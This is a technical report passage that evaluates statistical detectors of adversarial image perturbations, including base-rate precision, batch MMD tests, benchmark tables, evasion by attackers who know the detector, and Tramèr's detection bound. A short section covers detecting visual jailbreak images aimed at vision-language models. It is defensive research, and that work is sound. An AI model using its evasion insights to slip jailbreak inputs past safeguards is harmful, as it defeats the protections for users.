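Suppose a service receives a million images, 100 of them perturbed. Its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, which would look very good in most published tests.

| | Perturbed | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,094 alarms, and only 95 of them, or 0.9%, are correct. An analyst would have to check about 106 flagged images to find one attack. In general, if a share s of the inputs is perturbed,

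precision = s × TPR ÷ [s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR]

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500. To demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, a researcher would need to test about 32,000 clean images with no false alarms. None of the tests described in this section used that many, although the residual filter's threshold came from a larger set.

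Published precision figures can be misleading because researchers usually test on similar numbers of clean and attacked inputs. For example, the best combination of noise-flooding scores had a precision of 91.8%, but with 100 attacks in a million commands, the same detector would produce about 79,000 false alarms and 94 correct ones, for a precision of 0.1%.

One remedy is to use the fast detector as a filter and send the inputs it flags to a slower second test. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would flag 90 of the 95 attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 clean images, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The actual gain is often smaller, because a grainy photograph may trigger both tests if both respond to noise.

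### Running several tests

Many detectors combine several statistics, each of which adds its own false alarms. If an input counts as perturbed when any of m independent tests flags it, and each test has a false positive rate of α, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If five independent tests each flag 1% of clean inputs, at least one test will flag 4.9% of clean inputs. With ten tests at 5% each, the combined rate is 40%. The combined rate is lower if the tests tend to flag the same clean inputs, and in any case it can't exceed the number of tests times the rate for each test.

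The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. With five tests and a combined limit of 1%, each test gets 0.2%. This works no matter how the tests depend on one another, but it makes every threshold stricter, so the detector misses more attacks. It also needs more clean inputs, because a conformal p-value of 0.2% requires at least 499 of them, while 1% requires only 99.

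Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. A better approach is to merge their results into one score, calculate it for every clean input, and set a single threshold from those clean scores, which already reflect any overlap. To merge results, the multi-layer version of SAEgis averages the feature counts from three layers of the model, and feature squeezing keeps the largest score from any of its squeezers. Researchers who try many statistics and report the best one should measure its error rates on inputs they didn't use to choose it.

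Another option is to require several tests to agree. Rajaratnam and Kalita tried this with their five versions of noise flooding. The published precision and true positive rates imply that the versions each flagged between 10% and 19% of clean commands. If their errors were independent, at least three of the five would wrongly flag the same clean command only about 2% of the time, but the measured precision of the majority vote implies that this happened about 12% of the time.

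The vote did slightly worse on clean commands than the single best version because several versions often misclassified the same commands. Requiring four votes instead of three worked best on the training data. On the test data, this change lowered the implied false positive rate to about 9% and the true positive rate from 93.6% to 92.2%.

### Testing a batch of inputs

If an attacker sends many perturbed images, a defender can test them together. Differences too small to detect in one image may be detectable across many, as they are when researchers compare the average total variation of clean and attacked collections. A batch test compares new inputs with clean reference inputs to check whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

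Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between the two sets. It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is exp(−d² ÷ 2w²), where d is the distance between the inputs and w is a width that the researcher chooses. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average similarity within the clean set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

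where the averages within a set leave out the comparison of an input with itself. If the sets come from the same distribution, the three terms roughly cancel. If they differ, inputs resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set, and the result is positive.

In a small example with single numbers in place of images, the clean set is 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new set is 5, 6, 7 and 8, and w is 1. The average similarity is 0.35 within each set and 0.057 between them, so MMD² is 0.35 + 0.35 − 2 × 0.057 = 0.59.

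A permutation test determines whether 0.59 is unusually large:

1. Put all eight numbers together.
2. Divide them into two groups of four in every possible way. There are 70 ways.
3. Calculate MMD² for each division.
4. Find the share of divisions with a value at least as high as the original one.

Only the original division and the one that swaps its two groups reach 0.59. The p-value is 2 ÷ 70, or 2.9%, so a test with a 5% limit flags the batch. If all eight numbers came from the same distribution, every division would be equally likely and the test would raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Conformal p-values rely on the same reasoning. Larger sets have too many divisions to try them all, so programs try a random selection.

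### How many images a batch test needs

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse and colleagues (2017) applied an MMD test to raw inputs, without using the model under attack. They resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large the discrepancy would be by chance, and used a 5% significance level. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given sample size if all 200 repetitions of the test flagged it.

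These were the sample sizes for MNIST digits. The saliency-map attack changes the most influential pixels one after another. The last two attacks target models simpler than neural networks.

| Attack | Size of the change | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70 grey levels | 50 |
| Saliency map, on a neural network | 16 pixels on average | 100 |
| Attack on a support vector machine | budget of 0.25 | 10 |
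| Attack on a decision tree | 1 pixel on average | more than 500 |

The test also works on data other than images. It needed 10 to 50 samples to detect the attacks on Android malware data and medical measurements. In each case, it passed about 95% of clean batches, as expected with a 5% limit on false alarms. But the FGSM perturbation was far larger than an attacker would need on a photograph.

Grosse and colleagues also compared digits only with others of the same class, which reduced the sample size for the saliency-map attack to 50. Their text and table are inconsistent about whether this works best with the original class or the class that the model predicts. This matters because a defender doesn't know the original class of an attacked image.

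A batch test detects any change in distribution, including harmless ones. Clean test digits had an MMD of 0.105 from the training digits, and FGSM raised it to 0.603. Mirroring raised it to 0.306, and blurring raised it to 1.021, more than any of the attacks did. A batch from a new scanner or a camera with poor focus could therefore cause a false alarm.

### From a batch to a single image

A batch test can't identify which inputs are perturbed. Grosse and colleagues call this its main limitation and say it may be unacceptable in security-critical applications. They tried the MMD test with a single image, as well as simple outlier rules based on distances and quartiles, but many of these worked poorly on inputs with so many pixel values.

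To solve this, they added an eleventh output class to the classifier, alongside the ten digits. They trained a model, attacked it, and trained a new model to put the perturbed images in the added class. Two-thirds of the training images were clean and one-third were perturbed. They then attacked the new model directly. When it had been trained on the same type of attack, it put at least 99.8% of FGSM images and 83.8% of saliency-map images in the added class. It also put about 0.5% of clean digits there, and its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

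Adding a class for adversarial images to the classifier gives an answer for each image, but loses two advantages of the batch test. The defender has to retrain the classifier, and the result depends on the attacks used in training. A model trained on the saliency-map attack detected 96.6% of FGSM images with changes of 70 grey levels, but a model trained on FGSM detected only 9.6% of saliency-map images. These results show that a trained network can learn to recognize single perturbed images, but not that a simple statistic with a threshold can.

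### Batch tests since 2017

Newer tests need smaller batches, mainly because they use a model's features instead of raw pixels. *USAD* takes these features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, which makes it a response statistic in this report's terms. It is based on the observation that MMD mostly detects a shift in the average features, whereas attacks can also change how widely the features spread.

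The batch test combines two measures. The first, variance discrepancy, compares the spread of the features in the new batch with their spread in the clean set. The second adds random noise to each image several times and compares how the features vary, because perturbed images tend to be less stable under noise. A permutation test on the combined score keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for batches from the clean distribution.

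On CIFAR-10, the combined test detected nearly every batch of ten images perturbed by PGD with a budget of 4 grey levels. The best MMD test in the comparison, which combines several kernels, detected 75% of these batches. An earlier MMD test with model features detected 29% of them, and 83% of batches of 50.

Those batches contained only attacks. The next table gives the share of batches flagged when some or all of the 50 images were clean. The batches in the last row contained no attacks, so its figures are false positive rates.

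| Clean images in the batch | MMD with model features | Variance discrepancy alone | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 34.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 19.6% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| 100% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

With ten attacks among 50 images, the MMD test flagged hardly more batches than it did when there were no attacks. Variance discrepancy alone did much better than the combined test, which suggests the second measure mostly added noise at this proportion of attacks. The best combination of measures depends on how many attacks a batch contains, which a defender doesn't know in advance.

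Batch tests are unsuitable for rare, scattered attacks. If 100 perturbed images were spread at random over a million, nearly all of the 20,000 batches of 50 would contain none, and most of the others would contain only one. One image is 2% of a batch, and detection was already weak at 20%. If the attacker sent all 100 images in a row, they would fill at least one whole batch, and the combined test would almost certainly flag it.

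With a 5% limit on false alarms, the test would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every 20,000 clean batches of 50 images. A defender could set a stricter limit for each batch, but a batch would then have to contain more adversarial images before the test detected them. Testing overlapping batches as new images arrive would catch a burst of attacks sooner, but the extra tests would create more opportunities for false alarms.

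## How separation changes with the attack, the data and ordinary processing

In practice, a detector must handle fainter perturbations, unfamiliar attacks, photographs from other sources, and clean pictures that people have compressed, resized or sharpened. The attackers described below targeted only the classifier and did not know about the detector.

In the broadest comparison, a 2021 survey, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN (colour pictures of house-number digits). One detector uses an input statistic, the 18 natural-scene features of Kherchouche and colleagues. Another, feature squeezing, uses a response statistic. The researchers trained the 18-feature detector on the whole test collection, using PGD images with budgets from 8 to 128 grey levels, so its results against PGD may be too good.

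### Strong and weak perturbations

The table gives the benchmark's true positive rates for PGD with an L∞ limit. The 18-feature detector flagged 6.6% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 0.5% on SVHN and 21.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Feature squeezing flagged about 5% on each dataset.

| Images | ε in grey levels | 18 features | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.1% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 93.2% | 0.2% |
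| SVHN | 8 | 95.5% | 10.4% |
| SVHN | 16 | 99.95% | 0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 58.2% | 9.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16 | 83.7% | 2.0% |

Doubling the perturbation budget improved detection with the input statistic but worsened it with feature squeezing. At 16 grey levels, feature squeezing flagged a smaller share of attacks than of clean images. This supports Xu and colleagues' suspicion that squeezers cannot undo large changes.

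Mu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences*, found the same pattern on ImageNet photographs with the widely used ResNet-50 classifier. Their input statistic was the weighted rich model of Liu and colleagues, which needs the classifier to compute its weights. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of clean and perturbed images and tested it on the rest. The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. The last column gives results for the detector of Liang and colleagues.

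| Attack | ε in grey levels | Weighted rich model | Feature squeezing | Class change after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 4 | 98.2% | 53.8% | 67.5% |
| Iterative | 8 | 98.4% | 50.2% | 60.7% |
| Iterative | 16 | 98.5% | 50.0% | 47.9% |
| AutoAttack | 4 | 98.3% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| AutoAttack | 8 | 98.6% | 52.3% | 53.8% |
| AutoAttack | 16 | 98.4% | 48.7% | 41.1% |

Mu and colleagues set feature squeezing to flag 5% of clean images. If it flagged that share in the test, an accuracy of 53.8% means it caught about 13% of the iterative attacks at 4 grey levels. At 16 grey levels it caught about 5%, no higher than the rate at which it flagged clean images.

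The rich model's 98.2% is an accuracy, so it doesn't show how the errors divide between missed attacks and false positives. The false positive rate could be anything from zero to 3.7%. The paper also doesn't make clear how many of the attacks were absent from the rich model's training data. It lists the iterative attack at 4 grey levels as the training attack, but its description of the rich model's training gives only the number of image pairs.

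Attacks with an L2 limit can be much fainter. In the benchmark, one version of PGD changed Tiny-ImageNet images by an RMS of at most 2.3 grey levels and cut the classifier's accuracy from 65% to 1.3%. The 18-feature detector flagged 23.6% of these attacked images and 21.8% of clean ones, barely better than chance. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 7.4% of attacked images with an RMS change of at most 1.2 grey levels, compared with 6.6% of clean images.

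Kherchouche and colleagues reported almost perfect detection with the same 18 features. They tested PGD only with an L∞ limit, so the L2 results don't contradict theirs. But detection rates in the benchmark were also much lower for PGD with an L∞ limit of 8 grey levels, close to the budget they used. This may be because training on six budgets at once, most of them large, moved the boundary away from the weaker attacks.

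### Few-pixel changes and patches

An attack that alters only a few pixels affects some statistics far more than others. Suppose an attacker changes ten pixels of a greyscale 224 × 224 image by 200 grey levels each. The average absolute change over the whole image is 0.04 grey levels, but the RMS change is 2.8, because squaring gives large changes more weight. The median noise estimate barely changes, since at most ten of the 12,544 blocks of 2 × 2 pixels contain an altered pixel.

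The benchmark included two such attacks: the saliency-map attack and a pixel attack that works without the model's gradient. These were the true positive rates:

| Images | Saliency map: 18 features | Saliency map: feature squeezing | Pixel attack: 18 features | Pixel attack: feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01% | 99.9% | 15.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 78.2% | 36.6% | 67.2% |
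| SVHN | 90.2% | 93.1% | 81.3% | 98.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.0% | 28.7% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

Feature squeezing did better in seven of the eight comparisons. One of its squeezers is a median filter, which removes isolated odd pixels. The 18-feature detector detected every MNIST digit perturbed by PGD with an L∞ limit but almost none of those perturbed by the saliency-map attack. Its training examples had perturbations across the whole background, whereas the saliency-map attack alters only a few pixels and leaves most of the background black.

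Averaging residuals over the whole image dilutes the effect of an adversarial patch. If a patch covers 2% of the image and its residuals are ten times the usual size, the average residual rises by only 18%. Comparing blocks within the image, as some total-variation methods do, would show the full tenfold difference.

A neural network can learn to look for local changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, trained one on artificial perturbations, in four steps:

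1. Attack some training images with FGSM and fit a bell-shaped distribution to the resulting perturbations.
2. Shift the mean and spread of this distribution slightly for every batch of training images, so that the network sees many kinds of noise.
3. Draw noise from the distribution and keep it only at strong edges within the parts of the picture that attract attention or influence the classifier.
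4. Add the noise to half of the images and train the network to separate them from the other half.

The network detected adversarial stickers, glasses and masks on photographs of faces with an AUROC of 99.99%. But these are visible objects, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often the network flags people wearing ordinary glasses or masks.

### Why MNIST makes detection look easy

The next table averages the benchmark's results over all attacks that used the classifier's gradient or other internals. The mix of attacks and budgets differs somewhat between collections.

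| Images | 18 features: true positive rate | 18 features: false positive rate | Feature squeezing: true positive rate | Feature squeezing: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77.2% | 0% | 94.6% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.9% | 6.6% | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| SVHN | 54.2% | 0.5% | 35.1% | 5.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 44.8% | 21.9% | 28.6% | 5.3% |

Detectors get better results on MNIST partly because attackers need larger perturbations there. FGSM with a budget of 32 grey levels left the MNIST classifier 77% accurate, while 8 grey levels reduced accuracy to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on Tiny-ImageNet. Researchers therefore test MNIST detectors on attacks that would be easy to see in a photograph.

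The plain background of clean digits also makes noise easy to spot. By contrast, Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the high false positive rate on Tiny-ImageNet to its many noisy images.

A third reason applies to detectors that use the model. Aldahdooh and colleagues observed that the image regions that influence the MNIST classifier mostly follow the digit, whereas those that influence the CIFAR-10 classifier extend into the texture around the object. They suggest that this makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more sensitive to small changes in irrelevant parts of the picture.

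A detector trained on small pictures can do worse than chance on larger ones. In the supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, the network trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 40% to 43% on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, perhaps because it misclassified their natural detail as a perturbation. Training on both collections raised the AUROC to 99% or more.

### Attacks absent from training

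In December 2025, Yang and colleagues tested how well hand-designed image features transfer to new attacks. Their detector, *FeatureLens*, computes 51 numbers:

- Nine describe the Fourier spectrum. They are the shares of energy at low, middle and high frequencies, the concentration and average strength of the high frequencies, and the spectrum's entropy, skewness, kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) and contrast.
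- Thirty-nine describe brightness gradients: the mean, standard deviation and entropy, plus a 36-bar histogram of their directions.
- Two measure the density of edges and the average response to filters that pick out texture.
- One uses maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far the image lies from a clean reference set.

Yang and colleagues put all 51 features on the same scale by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then gave the features to three small classifiers: a support vector machine, a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and an ensemble of 100 decision trees. The share of mid-frequency energy and the entropy of the spectrum were among the most influential features. Dropping the 14 least useful features lowered performance by about 5%.

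The experiments used 3,000 clean and 3,000 perturbed images for each attack, with a fifth kept for testing. The perturbed images came from FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of ImageNet pictures that mislead many classifiers. The table shows accuracy on the attack used in training ("same") and average accuracy on attacks not used in training ("other").

| Training attack | Support vector machine: same | Other | Neural network: same | Other | Decision trees: same | Other |
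|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.8% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 93.2% | 99.8% | 92.4% |
| PGD | 98.1% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 95.2% | 99.9% | 94.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.4% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| DAmageNet | 98.2% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 93.8% | 99.5% | 98.1% |

The averages for other attacks are slightly inflated because they include a mixed test set that contains the training attack. The main text also gives no perturbation budgets for FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner, which makes the results hard to compare with those of other detectors. Two rival detectors that use the classifier averaged between 82.6% and 85.7% on other attacks.

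In Yang and colleagues' table of transfer tests, the support vector machine's four averages have a mean of 96.9%, which is higher than the average of about 95.2% they give for the decision trees, the classifier they rate best. The support vector machine was the least accurate of the three classifiers on familiar attacks, but its accuracy fell the least on new ones, perhaps because the other two had learned more details specific to one attack.

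The lowest result came from training the neural network on Carlini–Wagner and testing it on DAmageNet. Accuracy fell to 86.2%, but the AUROC was still 99.2%. The network therefore ranked nearly all the attacked images above the clean ones, and most of the errors came from a badly placed threshold. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a better threshold would raise accuracy to about 95.5%. A defender would need examples of the new attack to find that threshold.

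Detectors that use input statistics have an advantage when an attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model. In the benchmark, the 18-feature detector caught 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images that PGD had perturbed by up to 16 grey levels using the actual classifier, and 91.2% when the attack used a similar classifier. The same switch reduced the detection rate from 99.2% to 0.8% for a detector that measures how activations cluster in the classifier's hidden layers.

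Large trained detectors now transfer well among gradient-based attacks. On ImageNet, the network of Wang and colleagues had an AUROC of 98.6% to 99.4% against eight attacks it had not been trained on, with perturbations of 4 grey levels. On CIFAR-10, it detected 97.6% to 98.7% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%.

The perturbation budget used in training still mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained the network on FGSM at 4 grey levels and tested it on PGD at 2, its AUROC was about 95%. Training at 2 grey levels raised this to 99% and detected stronger attacks at least as well. A defender who has to choose one budget should therefore train on weak attacks.

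Attacks made with generative models were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 92.2% to 98.8%. These attacks concentrate their changes on edges and prominent objects, as the masks in the third training step do. Without the edge mask, the AUROC against one such attack fell from 92.2% to 55.5%. Another detector had an AUROC of 99.9% against ordinary PGD but 15.1% against this attack, which means it usually rated clean images as more likely to be attacked than the attacked ones.

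### Clean images after ordinary processing

Everyday processing can change a noise statistic as much as an attack does. A simple sharpening filter adds to each pixel the difference between that pixel and the average of its four side neighbours. This doubles the pixel's weight and gives each neighbour a weight of −¼, so it multiplies independent noise by √(2² + 4 × (¼)²), or about 2.06. The table gives the results of this and similar calculations for a photograph with natural noise of 2 grey levels.

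| Photograph | Noise in grey levels |
|---|---|
| Clean, unprocessed | 2.0 |
| Clean, taken in a quarter of the light | 4.0 |
| Clean, sharpened | 4.1 |
| Clean, halved in size by averaging 2 × 2 blocks | 1.0 |
| Clean, halved in size by keeping every second pixel | 2.0 |
| Unprocessed, with an attack of ±3 | 3.6 |

Both the sharpened and the dimly lit photograph are noisier than the attacked one, so no threshold on noise alone could flag the attack and pass the other two. A statistic that measures only the finest detail would respond even more to sharpening, which triples the strength of a pattern that alternates at every pixel. Compression usually reduces noise by removing fine grain, so a threshold set on heavily compressed photographs could flag uncompressed ones just for their natural noise.

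Mu and colleagues tested the weighted rich model on images that had undergone mild processing before the attack. The detector's training included no such processing. These are its accuracies against the iterative attack at 4 grey levels:

| Processing before the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation about 5 grey levels | 50.3% |
| JPEG compression, quality 95 | 96.5% |
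| Frost effect | 96.0% |
| Contrast change | 98.9% |
| Zoom blur | 99.3% |
| Shrinking, nearest pixel | 95.8% |
| Shrinking, average of nearby pixels (bilinear) | 98.7% |

Most of the changes were small, but noise reduced accuracy to 50% on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, which is no better than guessing. The paper does not report whether the clean images also had added noise. If they did, the detector must have flagged nearly everything; if only the attacked images did, it must have missed nearly every attack. The first explanation seems more likely because noise enlarges residuals, just as the attacks in the training images did. If so, the detector would also flag most photographs taken in poor light, where this kind of noise is common.

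Mu and colleagues' own detector varied by less than one percentage point across the six corruptions. It compares an image's features in the classifier's last convolutional layer with those of a clean image of the same predicted class, so pixel noise affects it less. However, it needs access to the model and must be retrained for each new classifier.

Accuracy figures like these do not give the false positive rate on processed clean images. For the 2018 histogram method for MNIST, the implied rate rose from about 2% to 19% on noisy images. The most informative test for a detector in use would be to measure its false positive rate on clean photographs alone, separately for each type of processing.

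### Images aimed at vision-language models

Yang and colleagues also tried their 51 features on visual jailbreaks, perturbed images that lead a vision-language model to comply with harmful requests. For each budget, they paired 500 clean ImageNet images with 500 attacked ones and set aside a fifth for testing.

| ε in grey levels | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| 32 | 92.4% | 95.8% |
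| 64 | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| no limit | 98.2% | 98.7% |

Simple image features can therefore detect such attacks, but these budgets are large. Even 16 grey levels is twice the highest budget in many tests on classifiers, and the detector still misclassified about one image in eight. With roughly 200 test images per budget, the 86.8% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The paper mentions both a training set of jailbreak images and a detector trained beforehand, so it is unclear whether the detector was tested on an attack it had not seen in training.

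SAEgis, the sparse-autoencoder detector, also screens images for vision-language models. The two detectors have not been tested on the same images, so their results do not show which is better.

### Published results side by side

The rows below differ in images, attacks, budgets and measures, so they are not directly comparable. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and budgets are in grey levels unless otherwise noted.

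| Statistic and source | Data | Attack and budget | Measure | Result | Threshold set on separate data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading digits, Zago and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | PGD, L2 limit | Best accuracy | 81.8% | No |
| Residual filter, *Detecting Adversarial Examples* | MNIST | PGD, 26 | TPR with no false alarms observed | 52.9% | Yes |
| SPAM, Liu and colleagues | ImageNet | Iterative, 2 | TPR / FPR | 94.1% / 6.0% | Yes |
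| Rich model, Bonnet and colleagues | ImageNet | PGD, RMS change of 0.22 | TPR at 5% FPR | 65.0% | FPR fixed at 5% |
| Weighted rich model, Mu and colleagues | ImageNet | Iterative, 4 | Accuracy | 98.2%; 50.3% with added noise | Yes |
| 18 natural-scene features, Aldahdooh and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | PGD, 8 | TPR / FPR | 58.2% / 21.8% | No |
| Fourier magnitudes, Harder and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8 | AUROC | 97.9% | Not needed |
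| Last principal components, Hendrycks and Gimpel | CIFAR-10 | Iterative, steps of 1 | AUROC | 92.8% | Not needed |
| 51 features with decision trees, Yang and colleagues | 6,000 images | PGD, no budget in main text | Accuracy | 99.9% | Yes |
| 51 features with neural network, Yang and colleagues | DAmageNet | Unseen in training | Accuracy | 86.2% | Yes |
| 51 features, Yang and colleagues | ImageNet | Visual jailbreak, 16 | Accuracy | 86.8% | Unclear |
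| Spectral flatness, Chen and colleagues | Synthetic speech | Audio jailbreak, 1% of full scale | AUROC | 100%; 57% against noisy or compressed speech | Not needed |

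## Attackers who know the statistic

Every result in the previous section's comparison table comes from attackers who tried to fool only the model. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge about a detector. An attacker with zero knowledge does not know which detector is in use. One with limited knowledge knows the detector's type and features but has to estimate the rest, and one with perfect knowledge also knows its design, training data and output. For a single published statistic, limited and perfect knowledge are nearly the same, because the formula is public and only the threshold may be secret.

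FGSM and PGD add noise to a photograph because nothing in these attacks keeps the noise low. When the attacker doesn't know the statistic, the detection rate shows how noticeable that noise is, but not whether the attack needs it to work. If the attack doesn't need the noise, an attacker who knows the statistic may be able to avoid it and still cause a misclassification.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tested feature squeezing on ImageNet photographs. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean photographs, it caught 67.2% of PGD images from attackers who didn't know the statistic but only 0.2% from attackers who did, both with a budget of about 26 grey levels. The images from attackers who knew the statistic therefore had more ordinary scores than clean photographs did.

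*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports similar results for four response statistics, including the classifier's highest class probability. On three image collections, aware attackers were limited to changes of 8 grey levels, and 97% to 100% of their images that fooled the classifier also evaded these detectors. The AUROC was between 0.6% and 37%, which is worse than chance. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would not help, because an aware attacker would adapt to the new rule.

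### One condition on many values

A threshold on one statistic places a single condition on all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph, so very different perturbations can satisfy it. In the four-pixel example for frequency content, one of three equally large perturbations left the score unchanged.

Using more features adds conditions that the attacker must meet, but usually far fewer than there are pixel values to change. Even the Spatial Rich Model, with 34,671 features, has less than a quarter as many features as a 224×224 RGB image has pixel values (150,528).

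Counting conditions is only a rough guide, because some restrict an image much more than others. The single rule that the border of a digit image must be black, for example, fixes hundreds of pixels. This may be partly why Hendrycks and Gimpel could not evade their own detector on MNIST. The count also doesn't prove that evasion is possible, since the attacker still has to fool the classifier within the perturbation budget. On photographs, however, changes of one or two grey levels often fool an ordinary classifier, which leaves the attacker a lot of room to meet one more condition.

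### Independent re-tests

Since 2017, independent researchers have re-tested many published detectors against attackers who know how the detector works, and have defeated most of them, including one that uses SPAM features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak detectors did not produce a strong one.

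In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all the original papers had included tests against attackers who knew of the defence. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues re-tested four detectors, including the SPAM detector of Liu and colleagues. The protected classifiers' accuracy fell to 0%, and every detector's AUROC was below 50%. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still describes feature squeezing and similar methods as routinely bypassed by attackers who know of them.

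The re-tests mostly covered prominent defences from leading conferences, so many of the simple statistics in the earlier sections have never been re-tested. The lack of a re-test is not evidence that a statistic would pass one.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general result linking detection to robust classification. In his proof, a detector is a complete system that either assigns a class to an input or rejects it, such as a classifier combined with a noise threshold.

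The detector is robust on an image up to distance ε if it accepts and correctly classifies the clean image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which it is robust. For a classifier that cannot reject images, robust accuracy is the share of images for which it correctly classifies every version within ε.

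The theorem states that a detector with a certain robust accuracy up to ε can be turned into a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy up to ε/2. The classifier is also at least as accurate on clean images. It works like this:

1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector accepts it, output the class.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and output the class of that one.
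3. If there is no such input, output a random class.

Suppose ε is 8 grey levels and the detector is robust on a certain photograph. An attacker changes the photograph by up to 4 grey levels. If the detector accepts the changed photograph, the predicted class is correct, because the change is less than 8. If the detector rejects it, the search will find an accepted input within 4 grey levels of it, because the clean original is that close and the detector accepts the original. The search may find a different input first, but that input is at most 4 + 4 = 8 grey levels from the original. The detector rejects any misclassified input within that distance, so the predicted class is still correct.

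The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. The classifier is impractical because it has to search too many combinations of pixel values. With changes of up to 4 grey levels, each of the 150,528 values in a photograph has nine possible settings, and the number of combinations has more than 143,000 digits.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier assigns a different class to any point within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepts an altered image, the classifier gives that image the same class as every point within ε/2, including the point halfway back to the clean original. That point is also within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is correct, so the altered image's class is correct too. But the detector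 also rejects some clean images, which lowers its accuracy on clean images to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Judging whether a detection rate is plausible

The slow classifier is impractical, but it helps check published claims. If a detector's results imply a classifier far more robust than any that exists, either the researchers have made a major breakthrough in classification or the results don't hold against all attacks. The proof doesn't rule out a breakthrough, but Tramèr considers one unlikely because the construction needs no extra training data and, on current knowledge, a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

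Most papers don't report robust accuracy with detection, but their error rates give a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − classifier's ordinary error rate

One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at half the distance. The table shows the same comparison for four detectors described in this report. Its second column gives the L∞ budget in grey levels, except for feature squeezing, where it gives the RMS change.

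| Detector | Budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, MNIST | 128 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | 0.7 (RMS) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | 10 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues, ImageNet | 26 | at least 7% | 5% |

The comparison for Hendrycks and Gimpel is rough, because their published tests used the smaller Tiny-ImageNet images. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr checked, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier better than the best known one. He attributes this mainly to a lack of tests against attackers who know about the detector. Most of the papers showed that a detector caught certain fixed attacks and then concluded that it was robust in general.

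The check also works for the simple statistics above. The rich-model detector of Liu and colleagues caught 98.1% of iterative attacks at 8 grey levels and flagged 2.0% of clean photographs. If the classifier misclassifies 30% of clean photographs, the bound at 4 grey levels, half the attack size, is 100% − 2.0% − 1.9% − 30%, or about 66%. That would have been implausible, because the best ImageNet classifiers in Tramèr's table had a robust accuracy of 55% at 1 grey level and 30% at 5. The 98.1% is believable for the iterative attack but not for all attacks of that size. Tramèr's figures are from 2021, so a check of a new detector should use current ones.

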